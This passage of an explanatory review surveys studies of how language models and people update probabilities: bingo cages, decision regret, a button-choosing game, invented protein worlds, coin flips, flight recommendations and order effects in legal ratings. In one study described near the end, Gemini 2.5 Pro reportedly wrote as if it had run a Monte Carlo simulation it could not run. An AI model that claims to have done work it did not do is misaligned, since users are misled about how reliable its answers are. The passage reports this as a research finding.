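Efficiency also does not reveal errors in the probabilities behind the choices, as with Holt and Smith's participants. These errors matter when the stakes are unequal. Suppose the correct posterior for cage A is 80%, but someone believes it is 65%, and wrongly picking A loses three times as much as wrongly picking B. Picking A is then the better choice only if its probability is above 75%, so someone with the correct posterior picks A, while the other person picks B. Mu and colleagues prove that only someone who has exactly Bayesian beliefs and acts on them without random error can choose optimally whatever the stakes.

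### From GPT-3.5 to o1

Mu and colleagues repeated two of the human experiments with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2022, 2023 and 2024. Each model run replaced one human participant and received the same instructions and draws. The temperature varied between runs, from 0.01 to 1.2. None of the three models has a reasoning mode, but they could write out their working before answering.

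In the Wisconsin experiment, the models chose between cages after six draws. In Holt and Smith's laboratory experiment, they gave a probability after at most four draws, which Mu and colleagues scored in the same way as people's. The newest version of the study, from December 2025, gives these results:

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin, decision efficiency | 84.9% | 96.0% | 97.5% | 96.5% |
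| Wisconsin, accuracy | 59.4% | 77.7% | 85.5% | 81.9% |
| Holt and Smith, decision efficiency | 75.0% | 93.0% | 99.4% | 96.0% |
| Holt and Smith, accuracy | 58.1% | 84.0% | 98.2% | 87.4% |

In the first version of the study, from February 2025, Mu and colleagues expressed the gaps as percentages of the human score. They reported that GPT-3.5 was 12.1% less efficient than people in the Wisconsin experiment and 21.9% less efficient in Holt and Smith's, while GPT-4o was 1% and 3.5% more efficient. In the newest table, GPT-3.5 is behind people by 11.6 and 21.0 percentage points, and GPT-4o is ahead by 1.0 and 3.4. In a bigger change between versions, Mu and colleagues first called Bayes' rule the best single model of human choices but now firmly reject the idea that people's choices follow it.

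GPT-3.5 did very badly at stating probabilities. The correct posterior explained less than 1% of the variation in its answers, compared with 64% for people and 88% for GPT-4o. In one group of runs, its typical answer was 100% when the correct figure was 10%. Mu and colleagues blame GPT-3.5's poor results on its neglect of the prior, which they found in most of its written answers. But it must have made other mistakes too, at least when choosing between cages. In the California version of the game, which used the same cages, someone who ignores the prior but reads the sample correctly has an efficiency of about 96%.

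GPT-4o's lead over people in the Wisconsin experiment is small. The standard errors are 0.2 points for the model and 0.5 for the people, so the one-point difference in efficiency could easily be due to chance. The best group of Wisconsin students had an efficiency of 99.5%, higher than GPT-4o's average. The difference in accuracy is more convincing.

GPT-4o's advantage is much clearer in Holt and Smith's experiment, probably because the arithmetic is easier. Light balls make up two thirds of one cup and one third of the other, so each light ball doubles the odds and each dark ball halves them. In the Wisconsin cages, an N ball multiplies the odds by 4/3 and any other ball by 2/3, so six draws produce awkward fractions. Most of GPT-4o's remaining errors were calculation mistakes.

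Mu and colleagues also tested o1, OpenAI's first model with a reasoning mode, in what they call a limited analysis. They report that its efficiency was close to 100% but give no table. They also report that their main results for the other three models held when the story was about fish in ponds, and when the prompt asked for the answer alone.

### Estimating a probability from records

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested much newer models on a different kind of problem. The model receives a table of past cases, each with up to five features and an outcome, all marked 0 or 1, followed by the features of a new case. In one conversation, it gives the probability that the new case's outcome is 1. In each of nine others, it labels the case positive or negative, given a different pair of penalties for false positives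 and false negatives.

In the simplest version, the table has no features, only 50 outcomes, and the correct probability is the share that are 1. The model does not have to combine a prior with likelihoods, because the counts already include the base rate, as they do in the count version of the mammogram problem. This makes the probability easier to find than in a word problem, but the model must also weigh it against the costs, which adds difficulty.

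Sun and colleagues measure the quality of a decision by its regret, meaning how much more it costs on average than the best available decision. Let p\* be the correct probability and p̂ the one that the model reports. Let L(a, p) be the expected cost of action a when the probability is p. Three actions matter: the best one, a\*; the one the model chose, â; and the one that would be best if the model's reported probability were correct, which we can call a′. Then

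total regret = L(â, p\*) − L(a\*, p\*)

belief loss = L(a′, p\*) − L(a\*, p\*)

optimization residual = L(â, p\*) − L(a′, p\*)

and total regret is the sum of the other two. Belief loss is the cost of acting on the wrong probability. The residual is the cost, or sometimes the benefit, of not acting on the probability that the model reported.

Take a case where the correct probability is 40%, a false positive costs 3 and a false negative costs 7. Labelling the case positive costs 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 on average, and labelling it negative costs 0.4 × 7 = 2.8, so positive is better. A positive label is the better choice whenever the probability is above 3 ÷ (3 + 7), or 30%. The regret then depends on what the model reports and does:

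| Reported probability | Model's label | Belief loss | Residual | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | negative | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 40% | negative | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 25% | positive | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 35% | positive | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, two mistakes cancel out. In the last row, the reported probability is wrong but on the right side of 30%, so the error adds no regret. Because an error that does no harm at one threshold often does at another, Sun and colleagues use nine pairs of costs, with thresholds from 10% to 90%. To make the results comparable, they divide each regret by the cost of the worst possible mistake, which is 7 in this example. On this scale, tossing a coin for every decision would give an average regret of about 0.22.

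### What the 2026 models got right and wrong

With no features or one, GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning effort had zero regret at every threshold. So did Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro at high effort. With more features, small losses appeared:

| Model | Reasoning effort | Regret, three features | Regret, five features | Belief loss, five features | Residual, five features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
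| GPT-5.5 | medium | 0.005 | 0.021 | 0.017 | 0.005 |
| GPT-5.5 | none | 0.029 | 0.034 | 0.015 | 0.019 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | high | 0.005 | 0.022 | 0.016 | 0.007 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | none | 0.007 | 0.020 | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | high | 0.005 | 0.018 | 0.020 | −0.002 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | medium | 0.011 | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.000 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | none | 0.060 | 0.057 | 0.014 | 0.043 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | none | 0.149 | 0.093 | 0.031 | 0.061 |

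Sun and colleagues conclude that, for the models that handle the simple cases perfectly, belief loss is the main problem as inference gets harder. This is true by their measure, but the models may not be making arithmetic errors. In the three-feature and five-feature tables, the chance of a positive outcome depends only on how many features are marked 1, not on which ones, and the prompt doesn't include this rule. Suppose a new five-feature case has its first and third features marked 1, and 20 of the 50 past cases with two marked features were positive. The correct answer is 40%. But only about five of those 50 cases would have those same two features marked, and if three of the five were positive, a model that counts exact matches would answer 60%.

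GPT-5.5 seems to have done exactly this. When Sun and colleagues rescored the same answers using the share of positive outcomes among exact matches as the correct probability, GPT-5.5's regret at medium effort fell to practically zero with both three and five features. The other leading models with reasoning also improved, most of them nearly as much. They apparently counted the matching rows correctly but either failed to detect the pattern that would have let them use more of the data or did not rely on it. This is a limitation, since a good statistician would hesitate to rely on five rows. But the problem did not state everything needed to reach the official answer, because a Bayesian would also need a prior over how features might affect outcomes.

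The prompts required a single line with no extra text, so a model with its reasoning mode off could not write out its working. In the three-feature test, GPT-5.5 reported probabilities almost as good without reasoning as with it, with a belief loss of 0.007 compared with 0.005. However, its residual was 0.022, compared with zero at medium effort. It usually had a reasonable probability but then made the wrong decision given the costs.

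To find out why, Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the probabilities it had reported, left out the table, and asked only for the decisions. At medium reasoning effort, every decision was the best one for the stated probability. Without reasoning, 88% of decisions were, about the same as when the model had the table and no probability. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini clearly benefited from reasoning, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did about equally well with and without it, so a reasoning mode isn't always necessary for this task.

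These models are no longer the strongest available, and the simple versions of the test already can't distinguish between the best of them. Harder versions will need to state how the features relate to the outcome, or accept more than one answer as correct.

### Training for better probabilities or better decisions

Sun and colleagues also trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to see whether better probabilities lead to better decisions. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers to each question and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. One version was trained to report probabilities, and its reward was 1 minus the squared difference between the reported and correct figures. A second was trained to make decisions, and its reward was 1 minus the regret. A third was trained on an equal mix of the two kinds of question. A fourth stated a probability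 and then made a decision, with one reward for an accurate probability and another for a decision consistent with the probability it stated.

The first of three tasks used tables of 300 cases with five features. In the second, the model read a short description of the weather and decided whether to issue a hail warning. In the third, it read a clinical note and decided whether to send the patient for further evaluation for a respiratory infection. The notes and weather reports came from simulations, so the correct probabilities were known. The table below gives the changes in total regret and belief loss, in that order, when the trained model reported probabilities and made decisions in separate conversations. Negative numbers are improvements.

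| Reward for | Tables of cases | Hail warnings | Clinical notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities only | −0.031 / −0.045 | −0.024 / −0.125 | −0.025 / −0.079 |
| Decisions only | −0.015 / −0.013 | −0.184 / −0.020 | −0.180 / −0.035 |
| Half and half | −0.042 / −0.048 | −0.159 / −0.136 | −0.153 / −0.069 |
| Probability, then a matching decision | −0.041 / −0.046 | −0.008 / −0.136 | −0.042 / −0.076 |

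On the hail and clinical tasks, rewarding decisions greatly improved the decisions but barely improved the reported probabilities, and rewarding probabilities did the reverse. On the tables of cases, rewarding decisions improved neither much. The fourth method produced good probabilities, but on the hail task the model hardly used them when it decided in a separate conversation. Regret on that task fell by 0.008 with separate conversations and by 0.122 when the model had access to its stated probability.

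Sun and colleagues suggest that training on decisions alone teaches a model to go straight from the evidence to an action without estimating a probability. When the decision-trained model had to state a probability before deciding, most of its improvement disappeared, which supports this explanation. Regret fell by only 0.032 on the hail task and 0.073 on the clinical one. However, the model may have learned better probabilities but been unable to put them into words, and then been misled by the inaccurate ones it stated. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the probability a model reports may not be the one it uses.

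Sun and colleagues gave the model trained on clinical decisions a third option that it had never seen in training, which was to defer the decision when the probability was neither high nor low. Its regret was still 0.123 lower than the untrained model's, but its belief loss was only 0.013 lower. If the model learned a shortcut, the shortcut isn't very narrow. On the hail task, training another small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on decisions similarly cut its regret by 0.126 and left its belief loss almost unchanged.

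## How well do models update as evidence arrives in steps?

Several models from 2025 and 2026 can update almost perfectly on a sequence of evidence when their reasoning mode is on and the prompt states the likelihoods. With little or no reasoning, the same models make large errors and gain little from extra evidence. In the one study that compared them, people were better than every model at deciding which evidence to collect.

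### Each posterior becomes the next prior

Take the two bingo cages again, with a prior of one third for cage A. This time the respondent sees one ball at a time and gives a probability after each. An N ball multiplies the odds of cage A by 4/3, and any other ball multiplies them by 2/3. Suppose the first two balls carry an N and the third does not:

| Ball | Odds of A before | Likelihood ratio | Odds of A after | Probability of A after |
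|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 1/2 | 4/3 | 2/3 | 40% |
| N | 2/3 | 4/3 | 8/9 | 47% |
| other | 8/9 | 2/3 | 16/27 | 37% |

The posterior after each ball is the prior for the next one. Someone who waited for all three balls and then multiplied the original odds by the three ratios would also get odds of 16/27, or a probability of 37%. The order of the balls doesn't change the final answer. If the ball without an N came first, the probabilities after each ball would be 25%, 31% and 37%.

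Researchers can test a model by comparing its answer with the Bayesian reference after each step, or by presenting the same evidence in two orders and checking whether the final answers agree. The second test works even when nobody knows the correct answer.

When evidence arrives in steps, a reasoner may also have to choose what evidence to gather next, which word problems don't require. For example, a doctor who has one test result can often choose which test to order next. Bayes' rule gives the right conclusion from any result, but choosing a test requires considering beforehand what each possible result would show.

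### Choosing evidence and drawing conclusions from it

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, designed a game that measures these two skills separately. The player faces four buttons. One lights up red 90% of the time and green otherwise, while the other three light up red half the time. The game lasts 2 to 15 rounds. In each round, up to three buttons are unavailable, and the player presses one of the rest. After the last round, the player says which button is biased. Only this answer scores points, so the presses only provide evidence. In a live competition, 46 people completed 100 games each. The language models played a text version and had to answer with a single letter, though those with a reasoning mode could write out their reasoning first.

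Each red light multiplies the odds that a button is the biased one by 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8, and each green light multiplies them by 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2. These odds start at 1 to 3. After two red lights, the chance that the button is biased is 52%, but a green light on the third press lowers it to 18%.

Because a green light is such strong evidence, it helps to keep testing the button most likely to be biased. Suppose the player presses button A first and it lights up red. A now has a 37.5% chance of being the biased button, and each of the others has 20.8%. A common measure of a test's value is its expected information gain, the average reduction in uncertainty it should bring, in bits. Pressing A again has an expected gain of 0.13 bits, compared with 0.09 for a new button. Guiomar and colleagues calculated exactly that the best policy with these settings is always to press the available button that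 is most likely to be biased, and to name the most likely one at the end.

That policy wins 67.8% of games, compared with 25% for guessing. The policy can't do much better because short games provide little evidence. People won about 61%, roughly the same as GPT-5 mini, the best of the models.

To separate the two skills, Guiomar and colleagues calculated how often an ideal Bayesian would have won after seeing exactly what each player saw. The difference between 67.8% and this figure is the player's sampling loss, which is the cost of pressing the wrong buttons. The difference between this figure and the player's actual success rate is the inference loss, the cost of drawing the wrong conclusion from the lights. Eight models played at both low and high reasoning effort:

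| | Sampling loss | Inference loss |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 points | 5.8 points |
| Eight models, low effort | about 8 points | about 14 points |
| The same eight models, high effort | 5.1 points | 2.9 points |

More reasoning cut inference loss by an average of 10.9 points and sampling loss by 3.0. Sampling loss was smaller to begin with, but reasoning also removed a smaller share of it, a little over a third compared with about four fifths of inference loss. With high reasoning effort, the models interpreted evidence better than people did but chose it less well, and the two differences nearly cancelled out.

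All 36 combinations of model and setting had a higher sampling loss than people. The difference was statistically significant for all but Gemini 2.5 Pro at high effort, which came closest to people with a loss of 2.8 points. At the end of a game, the reasoning models usually named the most probable button, but while gathering evidence they pressed it much less often than people did, despite reasoning at length. The open model gpt-oss-20b, for example, wrote roughly 8,000 to 12,000 tokens (words or word fragments) per round when choosing a button to press, compared with 2,000 to 5,000 when giving its final answer.

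The comparison with people has two weaknesses. Models could name an unavailable button and waste the round, while people's screens prevented them from pressing one, so part of the models' sampling loss may come from not following instructions. The best policy was also very intuitive, since it amounted to sticking with the favourite. People might lose their advantage in a game with a less intuitive best policy, and Guiomar and colleagues tested only one set of probabilities.

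Their results also show that models gained more from additional evidence when they reasoned more before answering. The longest games had thirteen more observations than the shortest. Between the two, success rose by about 40 points for models at high reasoning effort, about 11 points for models that wrote only a short chain of thought, and about 3 points for models that immediately answered with a single letter. The last group included Centaur, a pair of Llama models that other researchers had trained on human choices in psychology experiments. The Centaur models played at close to chance, so learning to imitate people's choices in other experiments had not taught them to play this game as people do.

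### Writing out the whole posterior

The button game records only which button a player names, whereas Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, had models give a probability for every hypothesis after each step. In one of their two settings, a model has to identify a protein in an invented world with eight kinds of protein and six experiments. The prompt gives the prior and the distribution of each hidden attribute for each kind of protein, and describes how each experiment works. The model chooses an experiment, sees the result and updates its probabilities, up to six times. A program generates new names and numbers for each world, so the models can't have memorised the answers.

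In a smaller example with four proteins, one experiment measures a "Helix-Torsion Index" of −1.47. The index centres on −0.78 for a protein called Xylocorein and on 0.94 for one called Nebulase. Given the spread of each, the result is about 29 times as likely for Xylocorein as for Nebulase, and it practically rules out the other two proteins. With equal priors, the posterior for Xylocorein is therefore 96.7%. Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model from 2026, answered 64.3% without its reasoning mode and 96.7% with it.

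Filbry and colleagues measured errors by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If p is the correct probability of a hypothesis and q is the model's, the divergence is

sum over all hypotheses of p × log(p ÷ q)

which is zero when the two distributions are identical. Using natural logarithms, Gemma's answer without reasoning has a divergence of about 0.32. The measure penalises a model most heavily for giving almost no probability to something that may well be true.

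When they couldn't write out their working, all five open models tested diverged widely from the reference after a few experiments. By the end, each model gave the right protein at least 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal Bayesian that had chosen its own experiments. Two of the models, Qwen 2.5 32B and Phi-4, were from 2024, and the other three were from 2026. With reasoning switched on, the three 2026 models' divergence was close to zero however many experiments they had run, and their remaining errors were mostly arithmetic slips.

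Gemma 4 31B with reasoning also matched the ideal Bayesian's success at identifying the protein. This is consistent with the finding that models are poor at choosing evidence, because poor choices do less harm in the protein test. The test has six experiments and six steps, so a model that runs each experiment once ends up with much the same information whatever order it chooses.

The second setting was Twenty Questions, in which the model asked yes-or-no questions to identify an animal and could consider any animal. No official figures exist for how likely a "yes" is for each animal, so Filbry and colleagues asked the model for these likelihoods separately and combined them with Bayes' rule to get a reference. As in the doctor and nurse problem, the reference comes from the respondent's own estimates, so it measures consistency, not correctness. Reasoning brought all three 2026 models much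 closer to this reference, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

Language models that were simply prompted to do this kind of updating themselves, with reasoning, identified animals about as often as when they ran inside a system that leaves most of the work to code, and sometimes more often. Filbry and colleagues made the comparison by rebuilding that system, BED-LLM, which Choudhury and colleagues published in 2026, and testing both methods on the same three models. Engineers have often assumed that language models can't be trusted with the updating, and in BED-LLM the model only estimates how likely a given answer is for a given animal, while ordinary code does the rest.

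### When the calculation is too hard to do in writing

The protein test also has a hard version, in which the attributes influence one another and the experiments are noisy. The likelihood of a result is then an average over all possible values of the hidden attributes, and that average has no exact formula. The practical way to estimate it is a Monte Carlo simulation, which generates a huge number of random proteins of each kind and averages how well they fit the result.

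Filbry and colleagues gave this version to Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's leading model in 2025. In a small example with four proteins and equal priors, these were the probabilities after two experiments:

| Protein | Bayesian reference | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36.0% | 10.2% | 54.6% | 37.2% |
| Glycorectin | 21.6% | 0.8% | 45.4% | 21.4% |
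| Luminase | 16.2% | 4.3% | 0.0% | 14.8% |
| Somatoplexin | 26.1% | 84.7% | 0.0% | 26.6% |

With reasoning alone, the model gave 85% to a protein whose correct probability was 26%, after writing as if it had run a simulation it could not run. When the prompt told it not to simulate, it approximated by hand and ruled out two proteins with a combined probability of 42%. Once it could run code, it wrote a working simulation, and the small remaining differences were consistent with random sampling. Across all runs, access to code brought both the divergence and the gap in success close to zero.

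If the model used its posterior as the next prior, no later experiment could raise the two zeros in the third column of answers. It did not have to do that in these tests, because each prompt repeated the original prior and every result so far, so the model could redo the whole calculation at each step. The good results therefore show that models can work out a posterior from a complete record, but they are weaker evidence that a model could update correctly from only its latest probabilities.

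### Right direction, wrong size

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested models with no reasoning mode more closely. It used seven open models from 2024, from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with between 3 billion and 70 billion parameters. The models could not write out any working before stating a belief.

In the simplest task, the model sees up to 100 flips of a coin with an unknown bias. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the Bayesian estimate of the chance of heads after n flips is (heads + 1) ÷ (n + 2). That gives 4/6, or 67%, after three heads in four flips, and 76/102, or 74.5%, after 75 heads in 100. The models' estimates usually moved in the right direction, and larger models distinguished more clearly between coins with different biases. But smaller models' estimates often stayed too close to 50%, while those of larger models frequently went too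 far towards 0% or 100%.

The way Samanta and colleagues asked the question may explain some of the larger models' errors. They used the prompt "Predict the next flip", with heads and tails as the options, and treated the probability a model gave "heads" as its estimate of the coin's bias. But someone who knows that a coin lands heads 75% of the time should predict heads every time. A model that has learned to give the single best answer could therefore put almost all its probability on "heads" even if it has estimated the bias accurately.

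Gupta, Corona and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. They found that models broadly follow Bayes' rule when they update on flips of a biased coin, and that most of the models' errors come from poor priors. When the flips suggested a different bias from the one stated in the prompt, the flips had more influence. Samanta and colleagues think this agreement with Bayes' rule depends heavily on circumstances. Poor priors don't explain their own results very well, because a prior matters less with every flip and so can't explain why a model's predictions become more extreme as evidence accumulates.

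In a second task, the model sees a new user's ratings of 50 films, without titles or genres. It has to work out which of four types of viewer the user is, and predict the user's rating of another film. Samanta and colleagues measured the error in each answer as half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the Bayesian ones, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 100 is the worst possible. From the smallest Llama model to the largest, the error on the type of viewer fell from 61 to 45, but the error on the predicted rating rose from 28 to 53.

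Samanta and colleagues conclude that models can work out hidden facts without using them properly. In support of this, some models predicted better when the researchers named the type of viewer to which the model itself had given the highest probability. But the comparison with the reference is not entirely fair. The models were given only each type's average rating for each film, while the reference used the full distribution of ratings. As with the coin, a model that puts all its probability on the single most likely rating will also score badly, even if that rating is the best guess.

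### Teaching a model to update

Training might help if models do not update well by default. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Communications* in 2026) tested this with a flight-booking task. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights to a simulated traveller and then learns which one the traveller wanted. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. For each feature, the traveller may have a strong or weak preference in either direction, or none, which gives 624 possible kinds of traveller.

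Qiu and colleagues compared the models with a program they call the Bayesian Assistant. It starts by treating all 624 kinds of traveller as equally likely. After each choice, it rules out every kind that would have chosen a different flight. The likelihoods here are all-or-nothing, and correctly so, because the simulated travellers never make mistakes. After each round, Qiu and colleagues tested the recommendations on 100 new sets of flights, where a random choice is right a third of the time:

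| | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on the correct answers | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on the Bayesian Assistant's answers | 57% | 76% |

Most of the untrained models barely improved after the first round. Van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) say in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* that models without special training often fall back on simple assumptions, for instance that everybody wants the cheapest flight. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning did not help much, and neither did using 30 rounds instead of five. People, who advised a subset of 48 travellers, improved more than most of the untrained models but scored slightly lower than the largest ones. Both people and the untrained models scored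 far below the Bayesian Assistant. But the untrained models are from 2024 and early 2025, and none has a reasoning mode.

The last two rows of the table compare two ways of training the same small model. One version learned to imitate an adviser who always knew what the traveller wanted, and the other learned to imitate the Bayesian Assistant, which often guesses wrong in the early rounds. The version trained on the Bayesian Assistant did better, and the same was true for small Llama and Qwen models. This is probably because the Bayesian Assistant's answer can always be worked out from the evidence so far. Early in a conversation, the correct answer depends on preferences the traveller has not yet revealed, so a model cannot learn how to find it.

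Qiu and colleagues then tested how far this training carried over to tasks the models had not seen. The figures are for accuracy after the final round:

| | Untrained | Trained on correct flights | Trained on Bayesian Assistant's flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels, Gemma | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Hotels, Llama | 41% | 56% | 65% |
| Hotels, Qwen | 36% | 48% | 59% |
| Web shopping, Gemma | 54% | 61% | 73% |
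| Web shopping, Llama | 59% | 63% | 70% |
| Web shopping, Qwen | 43% | 66% | 69% |

The hotel task is the flight task with different features, so success there is not very surprising. The shopping task is a better test because it uses descriptions of real products and a much larger range of possible preferences. The trained models improved considerably on it but did less well than models trained directly on shopping. All the new tasks involve learning someone's taste from a series of choices. Qiu and colleagues did not test whether the training helps with a different kind of Bayesian problem, such as interpreting a mammogram.

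Qiu and colleagues also tested the models on the choices of 500 real people. The untrained models did well from the first round because people's preferences are fairly predictable, but only the trained models improved in later rounds. The trained models were also more accurate than the Bayesian Assistant used to train them. The researchers attribute this to the models being more robust to noise, since people sometimes choose a flight that doesn't fit their stated preferences. The Bayesian Assistant's all-or-nothing likelihoods are wrong for such people, because one careless choice permanently rules out their true preferences.

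Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, compared trained versions of Gemma 2 9B with the Bayesian Assistant. The version trained on the Assistant's answers made the same recommendation as the Assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on correct answers. Shuffling the first four rounds did not significantly change either figure. When the Assistant-trained version disagreed with the Assistant, it gave an average probability of 52% to the Assistant's second choice and 17% to the Assistant's last choice. The corresponding figures for the version trained on correct answers were 48% and 26%, so its mistakes depended less on how close the options were.

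This kind of training teaches a model to interpret choices, but the model does not select which flights the traveller sees. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) describes a way to teach a model both to choose questions and to interpret the answers. The teacher is a Bayesian program that also chooses questions, and the model learns to write out its beliefs before it acts. When recommending a film, for example, it writes down how much it expects the user to like each candidate, then picks the one with the highest rating.

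### Does the order of the evidence matter?

Researchers can test whether the order of the evidence changes a verdict, even though nobody can calculate the correct probability of guilt. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) used six simplified Polish criminal cases, each with one part that suggests guilt and one that suggests innocence. GPT-4o (May 2024 version) and GPT-5.2 (December 2025 version) each gave 720 ratings of guilt on a scale from 1 to 10. In roughly half the trials, the model gave only a final rating. In the rest, it also rated guilt after reading the first part. The human ratings come from an earlier experiment with 120 people, including judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and people with no legal background.

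| | Evidence of innocence last | Evidence of guilt last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, one rating | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| People, two ratings | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o, one rating | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-4o, two ratings | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2, one rating | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2, two ratings | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |

People and both models gave more weight to the evidence that came last. The effect was only about a third as large for GPT-5.2 as for people, and GPT-5.2 was the most consistent of the three on this measure. Bessis and colleagues still advise caution about using such models in legal decisions, because the order of evidence should have no effect on a court's decision.

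The extra rating should not have mattered either. In people, it strengthened the influence of the last piece of evidence, whether that evidence pointed to guilt or innocence. In GPT-4o, it raised the final rating of guilt by 0.7 points when the evidence of innocence came last and by 1.3 points when the evidence of guilt came last. In GPT-5.2, it raised the rating slightly, and only when the evidence of guilt came last.

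Bessis and colleagues also told the models to act as a legal expert, to think carefully, or to be ready to justify their answer. Telling GPT-4o to think carefully reduced its order effect by 0.32 points, but none of the instructions removed the effect. The prompt also told the models to write only the rating, which may have limited the benefit of telling them to think carefully, because they couldn't write out their reasoning.

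Samanta and colleagues found a related problem in conversations. In one of their tasks, a person describes a quarrel bit by bit, and the model estimates whether readers on Reddit blamed that person. When a simulated user told the story in a conversation, the models were less likely to predict blame than when they read the same facts as plain text. Larger models partly corrected this as more facts emerged. In a medical version, where patients described their symptoms accurately, five of the seven models gave the correct level of urgency a probability 5 to 17 percentage points lower when the format was conversational.

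### Why some results are so much better than others

The clearest evidence about the cause comes from two studies that varied how much the same models reasoned in writing. In both, the models answered poorly with little or no written reasoning and well with plenty of it. Size matters much less. Across 19 open models in the button game, the type of model (one that answers immediately, one that writes a short chain of thought or one trained to reason at length) accounted for 86% of the variation in success, while the number of weights accounted for 9%. *BayesBench* appeared in mid-2026, but its results are discouraging because it tested models from 2024 that could not write out their reasoning before answering.

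Writing out the steps helps a model most when there is a definite calculation to do. The prompts for the button game and the protein worlds state every likelihood, so a model that knows Bayes' rule can apply it directly. A criminal case does not state how often an innocent person would have behaved as the defendant did, so a model would have to estimate this however much it could write. The flight task falls in between, because the model has to work out how preferences lead to choices. None of the studies of flights or criminal cases let a model reason at length, so their poor results may be due to either the missing likelihoods or the lack of written reasoning.

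None of the experiments included Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. These systems would probably find the simple protein worlds easy, since smaller open models did well on them. It is harder to predict how well they would choose evidence. In the button game, the models understood the probabilities well enough to name the right button at the end, and the best policy was to press that button throughout.

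## What happens when models must supply the probabilities themselves?

Most of the tests so far gave the model the probabilities it needed. In the doctor and nurse problem, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to supply their own, and in almost every session they set one of them to exactly zero. Bayes' rule then gives the same answer whatever the prior, so the task could reveal very little about how models use a base rate, which was its purpose. Vitali and Banaji call the models "rule-based and rigid" mainly because of this zero.

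### The doctor and the nurse

Each session was a single conversation, so the model's earlier answers remained in its context. The model estimated the chance that the man was the doctor, then estimated it again after it was told who had performed surgery, which was the man in half the sessions and the woman in the other half. The question about likelihoods, the percentages of doctors and nurses who perform surgery, came first in half the sessions and last in the others.

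The table compares each model's 420 sessions with the 294 people from the original experiment by Cao and colleagues. The Bayesian reference comes from each respondent's own prior and likelihoods.

| | People | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median prior that the man is the doctor | 70% | 73% | 67% |
| Median share of doctors who perform surgery | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| Respondents or sessions that put nurses at exactly 0% | 34.7% | 99.3% | 100% |
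| Man operated: mean final answer | 86% | 96% | 98% |
| Man operated: mean Bayesian reference | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| Woman operated: mean final answer | 78% | 95% | 99% |
| Woman operated: mean Bayesian reference | 72% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Final answers of exactly 100% | 34.0% | 6.2% | 63.1% |

The models' priors were close to people's except in the estimates for nurses, which averaged 16% among people and practically zero for both models.

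On average, the models' final answers were within about five points of their references, and the answers that missed were nearly always too low. A model that says no nurses perform surgery should, to be consistent, be certain that the surgeon is the doctor. Claude often answered 100%, so this scoring makes it look more Bayesian than GPT-4o, which typically answered 95%. But anyone with the slightest doubt about whether nurses operate should answer below 100%, so GPT-4o's mistake may have been saying that no nurses perform surgery rather than giving 95% as its final answer.

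### What a zero does to the answer

Take GPT-4o's median prior, a 73% chance that the man is the doctor, which leaves 27% for the woman. Suppose that 30% of doctors perform surgery. The posterior then depends on the figure for nurses:

| Nurses who perform surgery | Likelihood ratio | Man operated: chance he is the doctor | Woman operated: chance she is the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 3.3 | 90% | 55% |
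| 1.5% | 20 | 98% | 88% |
| 0.5% | 60 | 99.4% | 95.7% |
| 0.1% | 300 | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| 0% | infinite | 100% | 100% |

The difference between the last two columns is the effect of the base rate. It is 10 points when the likelihood ratio is 20, less than one point when the ratio is 300, and zero when the nurse likelihood is zero.

Rounding a very small probability down to zero does little harm in this one judgment. If the true share of nurses is 0.4%, the woman's posterior should be 96.5%, so an answer of 100% is only 3.5 points too high. The rounding does more harm when further evidence arrives. For example, the surgeon's name might then turn up on a list of nurses, where a nurse is 50 times as likely as a doctor to be on it. Starting from a likelihood ratio of 20, the chance that the surgeon is the doctor should fall from 98% to 52% for the man and from 88% to 13% for the woman. If the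 nurse likelihood is zero, both stay at 100%.

### The order of the questions

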